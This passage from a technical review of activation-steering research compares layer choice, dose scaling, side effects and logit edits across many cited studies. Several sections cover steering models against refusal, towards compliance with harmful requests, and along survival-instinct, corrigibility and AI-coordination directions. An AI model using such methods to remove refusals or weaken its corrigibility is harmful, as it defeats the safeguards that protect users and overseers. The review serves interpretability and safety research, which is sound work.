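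At layers 22 to 24 of 28, the residual stream had an average length of 244 to 391, and the fear direction had a length of 33 to 59. A push as long as the stream would have been about seven times as long as the fear direction. Zhou expected such a push to take the activations far outside the range seen in training and produce broken text. Adding half the fear direction raised the share of unsafe buildings flagged to 75.7%, and subtracting half lowered it to zero. However, the addition only made the model more likely to flag buildings, and no better at telling safe ones from unsafe ones.

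Zhou's numbers are a good reason not to use a push as long as the residual stream vector, but a weaker reason not to measure pushes as a percentage of that vector's length. Half a natural contrast can also be expressed that way, as about 7%. Jeong and colleagues used pushes of 10 to 30%, which would be roughly 0.7 to 2 natural contrasts in Zhou's model.

A dose of one natural contrast is not always safe either. On Zhou's emotion-recognition task, adding one full contrast of fear cut accuracy, averaged over the four classes, from 61% to 34%. For sadness, no tested strength left the model usable. In the loan study, it took up to 40 natural contrasts to flip nearly all the model's decisions. The useful doses in the two studies differ by a factor of 80 when measured in natural contrasts, but only by a factor of about six when measured as shares of the stream.

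The size of a natural contrast also depends on how well the examples agree. Suppose the activations in each of 100 pairs of examples differ by a vector of length 10. If all the differences point the same way, their average also has length 10. If they point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the average has a length of about 1. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found this effect in real data, where individual differences had similar lengths across datasets but the steering vectors had very different lengths. A sweep measured in natural contrasts could therefore push least at the layers where the examples agree least, making those layers look harder to steer than they are.

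### Measuring the disturbance to the output

A further option is to adjust each push until it changes the model's output by a set amount. Researchers usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the probability of a token before steering and q is its probability afterwards,

KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q)

The result is zero when steering changes nothing. For small pushes it grows with the square of the coefficient, as prediction error does in the simplified transformer of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves this quadratic growth for vectors that go directly into the unembedding matrix. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) extends the analysis to earlier layers by including how strongly the logits respond to a change at the edited layer. If later blocks amplify an edit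 at layer 10 twice as much as an edit at layer 20, the layer-10 push should be half as long. A relative dose does not account for this amplification.

KL divergence increases with intended changes as well as damage. Suppose a model starts a refusal with 99% probability and otherwise complies. Reversing those odds gives a divergence of about 4.5, even if the edit has no side effects. A researcher who capped the divergence at 2 would therefore rule out this reversal at every layer.

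A low divergence doesn't guarantee success. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes attempts to switch a model's answer between pairs such as Hawaii and Oklahoma. No attempt succeeded when the divergence at the first token was 12 or more, and only 7 of the 19 attempts below that level did. The study uses the measure mainly to detect pushes that are too strong and then reduce them.

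For a layer sweep, the share of the stream's length is the best measure of strength to start with, because researchers can calculate it before they see any results. They should still test several shares at each layer. Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering rose with strength, peaked at a low or intermediate strength and then fell. The same share can therefore be too weak at one layer and too strong at another.

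### Vectors that enter at a different layer

Most sweeps compute a new vector at each layer, so both the vector and the layer where it is added change between tests. To separate the two, Tripathy and Buckmann took difference vectors from layers 40 to 46, where steering had failed, and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 flipped every approval when multiplied by 10, and it worked better than layer 24's own vector at the same multiplier. They concluded that the late difference was a meaningful signal that the late layers had learned not to respond to.

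Moving a vector to another layer also changes its length relative to the residual stream. Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied all the vectors by the same numbers without first equalizing their lengths, and the late vectors were longer. If the stream were ten times as long at layer 46 as at layer 24, a vector equal to 1% of the stream at layer 46 would be 10% of it at layer 24. Multiplying that vector by 10 would make it as long as the whole stream at layer 24. Some of the late vectors' advantage could therefore come from their length.

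The study's placebo test doesn't settle this because its vectors, which were differences between names associated with the same race, were much shorter. A better control would be a random vector at layer 24 with the same length as the one from layer 46.

A vector can also lose its meaning when it is added somewhere other than where it came from. Rajaram and colleagues took the difference between the unembedding rows for two image categories and added it to the image tokens. This direction should favour one category's name over the other's at the output, but at the image tokens it worked no better than a random vector. Vectors computed from the names' activations as text, at the same layer as the edit, did no better. A sweep that uses one vector throughout the network may therefore show where that vector works rather than where the behaviour is easiest to steer. Telling these apart would require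 testing vectors from several layers at several entry points, all at the same relative dose.

### Required strength near the output

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that steering became harder near the end of the network. For each refusal-related sparse autoencoder feature, they looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points. They tested the same eight positive coefficients, from 0.25 to 20, at every layer.

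| Model | Depth | Features that never reached the threshold | Average coefficient needed by the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 12% | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 85% | 27% | 3.84 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48% | 3% | 4.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86% | 46% | 4.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 0% | 6.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 0% | 6.71 |

When Khan and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B at 92% of its depth, the text broke down over so much of the tested range that they excluded the layer from their main analysis. They attribute this to the norm of the residual stream, which was about 188 at that layer and about 75 at 85% depth. In their view, steering with the same coefficients was therefore about 2.5 times as strong at the later layer.

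That explanation doesn't fit their steering formula, in which the coefficient multiplies only the feature's direction. With this formula, a longer residual stream vector would make each push relatively weaker. If the direction has length 1, a coefficient of 20 gives a push 27% as long as the stream vector when that vector has length 75, but only 11% as long when it has length 188. This could explain why more features miss the threshold in late layers, but it wouldn't explain broken text.

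Khan and colleagues may instead have multiplied each push by the stream's length. The push would then have been 2.5 times as long at the later layer, but its length relative to the stream would have been the same at both layers, so the growth of the stream wouldn't explain the breakdown. It is hard to tell which they did because they use the same symbol for both the largest tested coefficient and the length of the stream.

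The result for the 9B model at 86% depth is also ambiguous. Khan and colleagues note that the features that missed the threshold lowered refusals at a coefficient of −20, and conclude that these features needed a larger positive coefficient. But they counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which broken text rarely contains. At a coefficient of +20, this method matched an independent judge on only half the answers. The fall in refusals at −20 could therefore be partly due to broken text. They also selected a new set of features at each layer, so the late features may have had less to do with refusal.

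The results therefore don't show that late layers resist steering. The range of coefficients could explain why many of the features missed the threshold, and the breakdown at 92% depth remains unexplained. A fairer test would cover the same range of relative doses at every layer and keep increasing the dose until the text broke down. Khan and colleagues recommend adjusting the coefficients to each layer.

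### Sweeps with matched doses

Late layers can work best when steering strengths are comparable. Wu and colleagues set the length of each steering vector as a fraction of the residual stream's length, chose the layer and strength using some concepts, and tested them on others. All five Qwen3 models did best at about 80% of their depth. With the researchers' original settings, a layer two thirds of the way through the model and a vector as long as the residual stream, the share of concepts that passed their tests varied erratically between models, from 25 to 88%. With the selected settings, it ranged from 71 to 100%.

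Jeong and colleagues also matched relative doses in a Qwen model, but their best layers were much earlier. Wu and colleagues measured how much more likely the model was to produce words for the target concept than words for a control, such as Paris rather than Tokyo. A late edit can change that directly through the unembedding matrix. Jeong and colleagues rated whole messages for brevity, informality and how much information they gave at once, qualities that depend on many word choices. This difference in measurement can't explain every result, because the loan study also measured a choice between two tokens, yet Gemma responded in its middle layers.

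## Experiments that measure control and capability loss together

Most layer sweeps look for the layer where steering changes a behaviour most. Steering may also do the most damage at that layer, which only experiments that measure both effects can show. Raj's study is the most direct of these. It covers safety-relevant behaviours, sets an explicit limit on lost accuracy and checks the results on new questions. Studies that change the language a model answers in also measure both effects, but their results for late layers conflict.

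### Steering within an accuracy budget

Raj steered chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Besides sycophancy and refusal, the behaviours were hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct (favouring the model's own continued operation), myopic reward (preferring quick rewards) and coordination with other AI systems. Every test question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. The score was the probability of that answer when only the two counted:

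score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and b is the logit of the other answer. Control is the average change in this score.

Raj chose the layer by this score alone. A first scan steered at every layer with coefficients of +1 and −1 and found the layer where the score differed most between the two. A finer search then tried nine coefficients, from −2 to 2, at that layer and its neighbours. For each of these layers, Raj added the largest gain towards the behaviour to the largest gain away from it, and chose the layer with the highest total.

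After choosing the layer, Raj measured the change in accuracy there on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday scene). The limit on the loss was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A coefficient met the limit if the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval stayed within it on all three tests. Among the coefficients that met the limit, Raj chose the one with the largest gain in behaviour and tested it, unchanged, on questions not used in the selection.

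The best layers were 35 to 52% of the way through the three Llama and Mistral models, but 63 to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. In the Llama and Mistral models, a single layer at 42% depth performed best in 15 of the 21 comparisons.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 combinations. A setting passed if it still moved the behaviour in the intended direction and stayed within the budget on the new questions.

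| Budget | Combinations with a usable strength | Survived | Share of usable | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Under the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still moved the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 kept the accuracy loss within the limit. The average gain in the behaviour across all the selected settings was 12.4 percentage points, almost the same as on the questions Raj used to choose them. Random directions of the same length had an average effect close to zero, so the gains came from the chosen directions and not just from disturbing the model.

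Few settings pass the 1-point budget partly because the tests are small, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose the model answers 1,500 questions, and steering corrects 5% of its answers and makes another 5% wrong. The true loss is zero, but the confidence interval extends about 1.6 points either way. Measured accuracy would have to rise by 0.6 points to pass the 1-point budget, but could fall by 1.4 points and still pass the 3-point budget. Some of the settings that failed the 1-point budget may therefore have done no harm.

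### Layer and strength chosen separately

Raj did not search for the best layer and strength together under the budget. For example, if steering at one layer can raise a behaviour by 20 points, but only by 8 before accuracy falls too far, and steering at another can raise it by 15 points, all within the budget, Raj's procedure picks the first layer and ends up with a gain of 8. The reported depths are therefore the best for control, but not necessarily the best for control within the budget. Under the 1-point budget, 32 of the 56 combinations had no usable strength at the chosen layer, and some of them might have had one at another layer.

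Comparing the four models doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the differences in their results may have more to do with the models themselves. Under the 3-point budget, Qwen2.5 had the best survival rate (12 of 14) and Mistral the worst (8 of 14). Qwen2.5 also had the latest edits and the smallest average gain, 8.1 points against 16.3 for Mistral. This is consistent with the expected trade-off, in which later edits are less effective but also less harmful. However, Llama 3.1 gained almost as little, 8.8 points, from edits in its middle layers.

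One of Raj's experiments compared depths fairly, using a relative dose of 20% at each of seven depths from 25 to 75%. Raj steered with each behaviour's vector and measured the effect on the other six behaviours. These moved by an average of 3.6 percentage points at 42% depth, but by only 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths. The similarity between two behaviours' vectors weakly predicted which way steering with one would move the other, and barely predicted how far.

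Spill-over peaked at the same depth that came out best for control in most comparisons. This is evidence against the view that middle layers offer strong control with few side effects. The model's answers to such questions may be determined around this depth, which would make every behaviour easy to change there, including those the steering wasn't meant to affect. But the experiment covered only pairs of different behaviours, so it doesn't show how much control each depth gave at the same dose. If control at 42% depth was also several times stronger than elsewhere, the ratio of control to spill-over could be just as good there.

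The peak was also narrow. At 50% depth the spill-over was less than half as large, and Raj's selections include layers at 48% and 52%. A joint search could test whether moving an edit a few layers later, as seems possible, would keep most of the control and remove much of the spill-over.

### Losses that the budget missed

The budget limited losses only on the three tests that Raj included in it. With the settings for the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%. Both losses tended to grow with the relative dose, though perplexity did so more consistently than maths errors.

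The maths result is noisy because Raj used only 64 problems, so each is worth 1.6 points. Only 14 of the 56 combinations showed a clear decline on their own, but the average loss was three times the budget, which is hard to dismiss as noise. The likely reason for the loss, as with the adapters of Labiosa and colleagues, is that errors build up over a long solution but not in a single choice.

### Multiple-choice tests and free text

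Control also looked different in free text. Raj took the 3-point settings for three behaviours, had the models write full answers to 24 prompts per behaviour, and asked another model to rate from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. Raj didn't tell the rating model which answers came from steered models.

| Behaviour | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
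| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal did not increase refusals, and steering against hallucination made the models hallucinate slightly more. These figures also leave out the worst failures, because Raj removed prompts before the judging if their answers ran past 4,096 tokens without ending. With Llama 3.1, this happened to 7 of 24 answers when Raj steered against refusal and 5 of 24 when Raj steered towards hallucination.

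A multiple-choice score comes from one position in the text, and later words can contradict it. In an example Raj picked for its contrast, someone asks Llama 3.1, steered against refusal, how to avoid paying taxes. The model first declines to provide information, then lists ways to reduce a tax bill. A test that scored only the opening would count this as a refusal.

The test format may also favour some layers over others. If the answer that shows the behaviour is sometimes A and sometimes B, an edit near the output that makes "A" more likely on every prompt helps on some questions and hurts on others. To score well, an edit has to act before the model has matched its preferred answer to a letter. This could partly explain why Raj's best layers came earlier than those of Wu and colleagues, who scored words for the target concept.

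The choice of layer for refusal, at least, seems to carry over to free text. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, steered four models to comply with harmful requests. They gave the models' free-text answers a combined score for how unsafe, relevant and coherent they were, so broken text could not count as success. They tried four layers in each model and chose layer 14 for Llama 3.1 8B. Raj had chosen layer 13 for refusal in the same model.

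In three of the four models, the second earliest of the four layers, about 45% of the way through, worked best for compliance. Qwen2.5-32B did slightly better at 69% depth than at 44%, and 69% is within the range Raj found for the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B. But Qwen2.5-14B did best at 46%, so not every Qwen2.5 model is most sensitive in its later layers.

### Changing the language of the answer

Language steering is meant to make a model answer in, for example, German when the question is in English. The answer may stay in the wrong language or stop making sense, and these two failures are easy to tell apart. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) tests language steering with 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages.

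One measure is F, the share of answers in the target language according to an automatic classifier. The other is R, a rating of relevance and coherence by another language model. The benchmark combines them with a harmonic mean:

score = 2FR / (F + R)

An edit scores about 18% if it switches the language 99% of the time but leaves only 10% relevance, so a high result on one measure can't make up for a very low result on the other.

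*CLaS-Bench* computed difference-in-means vectors from 10 million tokens of text per language, scaled them to length 1 and added them at one layer at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, a coefficient of 1 was enough for scores above 80% in early layers, but strong coefficients there severely damaged the text. Later layers needed larger coefficients (5 worked best around layer 20 of 32), but the answers stayed coherent even under strong steering. The paper interprets this as a sign that later layers store language in a more modular way, so that one can change it without disturbing much else.

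This is the clearest published case of the common intuition about depth, but it has two weaknesses. First, the study's other model, Aya-Expanse-8B, did best when steered at layer 4 with a coefficient of 10, and its answers were still 92% relevant, so strong early steering does not always ruin the text. Second, the coefficients are not scaled to the norm of the residual stream at each layer, so the late edits in Llama may have been weaker than they look. If the norm at layer 20 was five times the norm at the early layers, a coefficient of 5 at layer 20 changed the stream by the same proportion as a coefficient of 1 near the input.

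Kang and colleagues got a very different result for late layers. Besides steering compliance, they steered English questions towards nine other languages, and the combined score at the last of the four layers they tested was close to zero in every model at every strength. The earliest layer, about 20% of the way through each model, worked best overall.

Early steering worked even though the early vectors for different languages were very similar, with cosine similarities of roughly 0.6 to 1. A vector towards German and a vector towards Korean must therefore share most of their content at that depth, perhaps something like "not English". The small difference between them was apparently enough for later layers to produce the target language, as one would expect if early edits act through the computation that follows them.

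### Reconciling the two language studies

The two studies share several researchers, the 70 English questions and one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their results are therefore more likely to conflict because of how they steered than because of which models they used.

The first possible explanation is steering strength. As in *CLaS-Bench*, Kang and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and used the same coefficients at all depths, from 1 to 8 in the Llama models and from 10 to 80 in the Qwen models. If late layers need more strength, as that benchmark found, even the largest coefficients may have been too weak at the latest layer. The answers should then have stayed fluent and in English.

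The studies may also mean different things by "late". Layer 20 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B is 63% of the way through the model, which is in the middle third. The first two layers that Kang and colleagues selected were at about 20% and 45% of depth. If all four were evenly spaced, the last was at about 95%, with one or two layers left to turn the edit into sentences in another language. Language steering could work well at 63% and fail at 95%, so the results need not conflict.

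Finally, the vectors were computed from different tokens. The benchmark averaged activations over ordinary running text, so its late vectors should favour German words in general. Kang and colleagues recorded activations only at the last token before the answer begins. Near the output, activations at that position are closely tied to the first word of the reply. Adding such a vector at every later word could push the model to keep restarting its answer, and the text would then break down.

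Too weak a dose would therefore leave the model writing fluent English, while the wrong kind of vector would make it write nonsense. The combined score is near zero in both cases. A decisive test would try both kinds of vector at the latest layer, raise the relative dose until the text broke down, and measure language and coherence separately.

So far, the language studies support only the claim that early layers in Llama 3.1 8B respond to small coefficients and break under large ones. Whether late layers offer a better trade-off at equal relative doses remains open.

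### An older test of which layers to edit

The advice to leave the first layers alone is older than these benchmarks. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, a method they have since revised, steered three models away from toxic or negative text and from English into Spanish. They trained a linear probe at each layer, which reads off the probability that the text is, for example, toxic. If the reading is above a chosen limit, the method adds the shortest vector that brings it down to the limit:

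θ = [ln(p/(1 − p)) − w·x] × w/‖w‖²

In this formula, x is the activation, w is the probe's direction and p is the limit. Suppose w has length 2, w·x is 2 (a reading of 88% toxic) and the limit is 1%, for which the logarithm is −4.6. Then w·x has to fall by 6.6, and dividing by the length of w gives an added vector of length 3.3. If the reading is already within the limit, the method adds nothing.

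Cheng and Amo Alonso steered every layer after layer 8, which is 25% of the way through the Llama and Mistral models and 31% through Gemma-2-2B. They chose layer 8 because the probes' accuracy stopped improving there. Probe accuracy alone would be weak evidence for where to steer, but they also compared sets of layers directly. They report that editing several layers worked better than editing one, and that it was best to avoid the first few.

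Cheng and Amo Alonso's method reduced toxicity and negativity while keeping the text natural, judging by the perplexity that a separate model assigned to it. Perplexity can detect garbled text but not lost knowledge or reasoning, so this result is only weak evidence about capabilities. The method brought the probe readings into the permitted range at the edited layers, but some answers were still toxic or negative even at the most extreme settings, which shows that internal control and behaviour can be only loosely connected.

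### The size of side effects and the prompting baseline

Yang and colleagues made the broadest measurement of side effects, comparing 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on up to 500 concepts. Their main result was that no steering method gave more control than a good prompt without more side effects. This result doesn't depend much on how they weighted the eleven side-effect measures in the average. In more than 99.8% of a million random sets of weights, no other method beat the prompt on both control and side effects. When the random weights heavily favored a few measures, the figure was still 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

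The table shows English-language results for four of the methods on 50 concepts, each method at its best overall strength. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 2. PSR is a trained method that learns a direction and adjusts its strength from token to token. Yang and colleagues tested it both at every layer and at layer 20 only.

| Model | Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
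|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PSR, layer 20 (77% depth) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference in means, layer 20 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | PSR, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | PSR, layer 20 (48% depth) | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
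| Gemma-2-9B | Difference in means, layer 20 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Difference in means, the method behind most of the depth studies, does badly here. In the smaller model, it increased control about a third as much as the prompt did and reduced relevance more than twice as much. Most evidence about early and late layers therefore comes from one of the weaker steering methods, and a layer that works well for it may not work well for a trained method.

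All the study's single-layer results, including those in its appendix, come from layer 20, so they can't show whether the same edit would have had smaller side effects at another depth. Comparing the two versions of PSR gives only weak evidence that depth matters. Limiting the method to layer 20 cut the gain by 40% in the smaller model, where that layer comes late, and by 13% in the larger model, where it is in the middle. The loss of fluency grew more than fivefold in the smaller model and by less than 50% in the larger. This fits the finding in *DIAL* that layer 20 is a poor choice for the 2B model, but single-layer edits may also work better in larger models at any depth.

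Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found larger losses with Auto Steer, a tool that automatically chooses which internal features to steer. Accuracy on MMLU questions fell from 66% to 46% in the smaller of two Llama models and from 87% to 73% in the larger. These drops of 20 and 14 points far exceed Raj's largest budget and show how much damage steering can do when nobody limits its strength in advance. The study compared the tool with prompts and did not vary the layer, so it provides no evidence about the effect of depth.

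Steering sometimes works better than prompting. *CLaS-Bench* reports that steering Llama 3.1 8B with difference in means scored 84.5%, against about 68% for an instruction to answer in the target language. The model often ignored the instruction, especially when the target was English. Aya-Expanse-8B, which was built for multilingual use, followed such instructions well, and the better of two prompts scored 90.2% on that model, against 83.1% for steering. Kang and colleagues found that steering beat prompts when the goal was both a different language and compliance with harmful requests, but did worse on average when the goal was a different language and a short answer. Steering has its clearest advantage when a model can't or won't follow the instruction, and the main such case in safety research is refusal of harmful requests.

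## Late-layer steering compared with direct edits to the output scores

If adding a steering vector near the output acts like adding a constant to the scores of certain tokens, late steering may change the word a model outputs without changing the computation behind it. Yuan and Vlachos tested this by steering a late layer and then editing the scores directly. Their study is the most direct comparison of the two methods, although some of its numbers conflict.

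### A repair that only changed the label

Yuan and Vlachos gave language models a premise and a hypothesis, and asked whether the premise entails or contradicts the hypothesis. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails that Bob is a friend of Alice, while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts the claim that Alice is married to Alice. They also treated "Alice is next to Bob" and "Bob is next to Charlie" as ruling out that Alice is next to Charlie, which is more debatable because three people standing in a triangle can all be next to each other.

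Llama 3.2 1B answered "entailment" to almost every question. It scored over 99% on the rules for which this is correct and 0% on the 4,957 questions whose answer was "contradiction". To correct this, the researchers took the difference in means between contradiction questions the model had answered correctly with the help of worked examples and those it had got wrong. They scaled this vector to length 1 and added it at layer 13 of 16 with a coefficient of 1.5. Accuracy on the contradiction questions rose to 100%.

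Applying the same vector to 500 questions for which "entailment" was correct reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" to 298 of them. Accuracy also fell to 44.2% with a vector built by principal component analysis, and to 35.4% with a vector built and tested on MNLI, a standard set of more natural sentence pairs.

The way they built the vector explains much of this. All the correct answers ended in "contradiction" and all the wrong ones in "entailment", so a difference in means can't separate detecting a contradiction from being about to output the word.

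The model wrote out some reasoning before giving its label. Steering only the final label token produced the full recovery, while steering only the reasoning tokens produced none. This is the best evidence that the vector acts on the label. However, the vector came from activations at the label, so a vector recorded during the reasoning might have worked on the reasoning tokens.

### Comparison with a logit edit

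For the direct edit, Yuan and Vlachos raised or lowered the logits of the label tokens by 3, to match the shift that steering caused. They compared the two methods on 100 questions from each of three other reasoning tests.

| Test | Unsteered | Late steering | Logit edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SpartQA (positions of blocks) | 71% | 29% | 29% |
| ProntoQA (chains of deduction) | 54% | 46% | 46% |

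The matching results on the three tests are weak evidence that the two methods are equivalent. On each test, the model went from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction", so its accuracies before and after add up to 100%. Any edit strong enough to make the model always answer "contradiction" would produce the same numbers. The original test set is more informative because neither method flipped every answer. Both methods ended at 68.3% accuracy there when applied to every question.

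A model that always answers "entailment" will score nearly 100% on rules for which that is always the answer, so the 99.6% starting score may not be the competence that Yuan and Vlachos take steering to have destroyed. Their test shows that the vector flips labels it should have left alone, but not that the model could reason about these rules in the first place. A cleaner test would use a model that answers both kinds of question correctly before steering.

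In one control, the researchers randomly mixed the successes and failures before taking the difference. This should leave no consistent direction, yet steering with the resulting vector also gave a score of 100% on contradiction questions. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. Mixing probably leaves a small chance imbalance between the two labels, which is magnified when the vector is scaled to length 1. If so, other random mixes should push the model towards "entailment" about half the time.

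An 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rarely answered in the required format, and it scored 0% on CLUTRR before steering and 100% after. Yuan and Vlachos conclude that steering forced the model to output a label that happened to be correct. This explanation fits the result poorly, because always giving the same label scores only 50% on CLUTRR, as Llama's results show, and the steered model gave a mixture of labels. Either the model was working out the answers and steering helped it state them, or the scoring contained an error.

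### The early-layer control

Late steering showed no side effects because Yuan and Vlachos switched the vector on only for rules whose correct answer was "contradiction", as they acknowledge. This switch requires knowing the correct answer in advance. The logit edit also scored 100% and did no harm when it used the switch, but it turned 5,196 correct answers into wrong ones without it.

They don't apply the same reasoning to their early-layer control. Steering at layer 2 raised accuracy from 63.4% to 78.9% but made 3,465 correct answers wrong. They describe this effect as weak and unspecific, and conclude that only the late layers allow such strong control over the label. But the early edit seems to have been applied to every question, so the fair comparison is with late steering applied to every question, which lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 68.3%.

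The logit edit spoiled 5,196 correct answers on the main test set of 16,384 questions. These account for all the errors behind its 68.3% accuracy, so it corrected every mistake the model had originally made. Steering at layer 2 spoiled 3,465 answers, a third fewer. If its test set was the same size, these account for all the errors behind its 78.9% accuracy, and it also corrected every original mistake.

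This is not good evidence that early steering is better, because the starting accuracies differ and the researchers used vectors of the same length at both layers, which probably made the early push larger relative to the residual stream. A smaller early push might have spoiled fewer answers or corrected fewer mistakes. The control also does not show that such an edit works only in late layers.

### Weak pushes and hidden thresholds

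Yuan and Vlachos give two conflicting accounts of the effect of lower strengths. In the main text, they describe coefficients of 0.5 and below as too weak to correct the contradiction questions, and 1.0 and above as strong enough to override every answer. But their results table shows 100% accuracy at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 with the vector applied to every question, and a drop to 68.3% only at 1.5, the strength they used in the main test.

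An appendix describes the perfect scores as recovery on contradiction questions alone. This can't be true of every score in the table, because a stronger push towards "contradiction" shouldn't make the model give that answer less often.

If the table is right, the main test steered too strongly, and the model would have answered both kinds of question correctly with weaker steering. This could happen even if steering only shifted the two labels' scores. Suppose the model puts 95% on "entailment" when that answer is wrong and 99.9% when it is right. The gaps between the two logits are then 2.9 and 6.9. Lowering both gaps by 5 flips the wrong answers and leaves 87% on "entailment" for the correct ones. In this case, the model could already tell the two kinds of question apart, but a general preference for "entailment" hid the difference.

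Adding a constant to the output scores would properly fix such a model. Repeating the main test at coefficients from 0.25 to 1.0 would show whether Llama 3.2 1B is this kind of model.

### Following the letter or the meaning

Multiple-choice questions can separate an answer's meaning from the token that expresses it. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. Cooking food on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. They built each steering vector with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vector. The vector for "expected" should now favour whichever letter stands for expected if it carries the meaning, but should still favour C if it carries the letter.

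Steering mostly favoured the original answer letter, even after that letter was given a different meaning. Across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, steering about 75% of the way through the layers moved the difference in log-probability between the two answers by 4.63 with the original letters. After each of five reassignments, it still moved the difference by 3.00 to 4.13 towards the old letter, while the shift towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. Steering followed the letter rather than its position in the list of options. The effect also depended partly on which labels were used. In Mistral 7B, it fell from 4.68 to 0.97 when Gao and colleagues replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z, and to 0.32 when they used digits.

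They repeated the experiment at four depths, keeping each model's vectors the same length at every depth. The table shows how much steering changed the gap in probability between the two answers, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the difference they report between the letter and meaning effects.

| Depth | Original letters | Towards the old letter after reassignment | Towards the meaning after reassignment |
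|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.8 | 6.5 | 12.6 |
| 62.5% | 24.1 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 30.5 | 21.5 | −2.1 |
| 87.5% | 17.1 | 16.0 | −4.8 |

An ordinary layer sweep keeps the answer letters fixed, so it would lead researchers to pick 75% depth, where the vector had no useful effect on the meaning of the answer. Of the four layers, only the one halfway through the network had steering that followed meaning more than letters, even though it looked worse in the ordinary test.

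Steering vectors of equal length may give a weaker push in the later layers, relative to the size of the activations there. That could explain why the effect on meaning shrank, but not why the effect on the letter grew over the same layers. The experiment did not cover the first half of the network, so its results can't be used to predict how early steering would behave.

Gao and colleagues also identified which part of the steering vector produced the letter effect. For each prompt, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activation would most favour one letter over another, taking the remaining layers into account. They summarised these directions with a few axes. The part of the steering vector along these axes made up 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest produced 1.0%. A vector built only from the letter-favouring directions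 moved the old letters by 41.7 points, almost twice as far as ordinary steering did.

The position where researchers record the activations also matters. When Gao and colleagues recorded them at the end of the scenario, before the model processed the options, the letter effect fell from 21.8 points to 0.4. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that the strongest steering vectors come from activations recorded when a model is about to produce the behaviour. Together, these findings suggest that some of this strength may come from information about the next token.

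One exception was Qwen2.5 7B, which followed meaning more than letters once the researchers also varied the symbols and the order of the options. Another was a dataset where models rate actions as bad, ok or good. Steering followed meaning there after all five reassignments, but the researchers had steered three of the four models about halfway through, the depth at which meaning had the larger effect on the first dataset. Depth could therefore explain much of the difference in results, although the datasets and coefficients also differed.

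Steering vectors can affect written answers and multiple-choice scores differently. Gao and colleagues applied published steering vectors to two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector strongly shifted multiple-choice scores towards the refusing option but did not increase refusals in written answers. The sycophancy vector made written answers more sycophantic but did not raise the sycophantic option's score.

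### What earlier edits add

Tool choice allows a similar test with answers longer than one letter. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied models that call a tool by writing its name, such as "get_weather". They averaged the activations for a few requests per tool, took the difference between two tools' averages and added it once, at the last token of the prompt.

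At the last layer, steering can change only the first token of the tool's name, because every later token is computed from unedited activations. Four of the 15 tools had names beginning with "get", so last-layer steering could not turn a call to "get_weather" into one to "get_news". This limited it to 165 of the 210 possible switches, and it produced 161 to 163 of them in the three most steerable models. Writing the first token of the new name into the answer worked for more pairs of tools than steering did.

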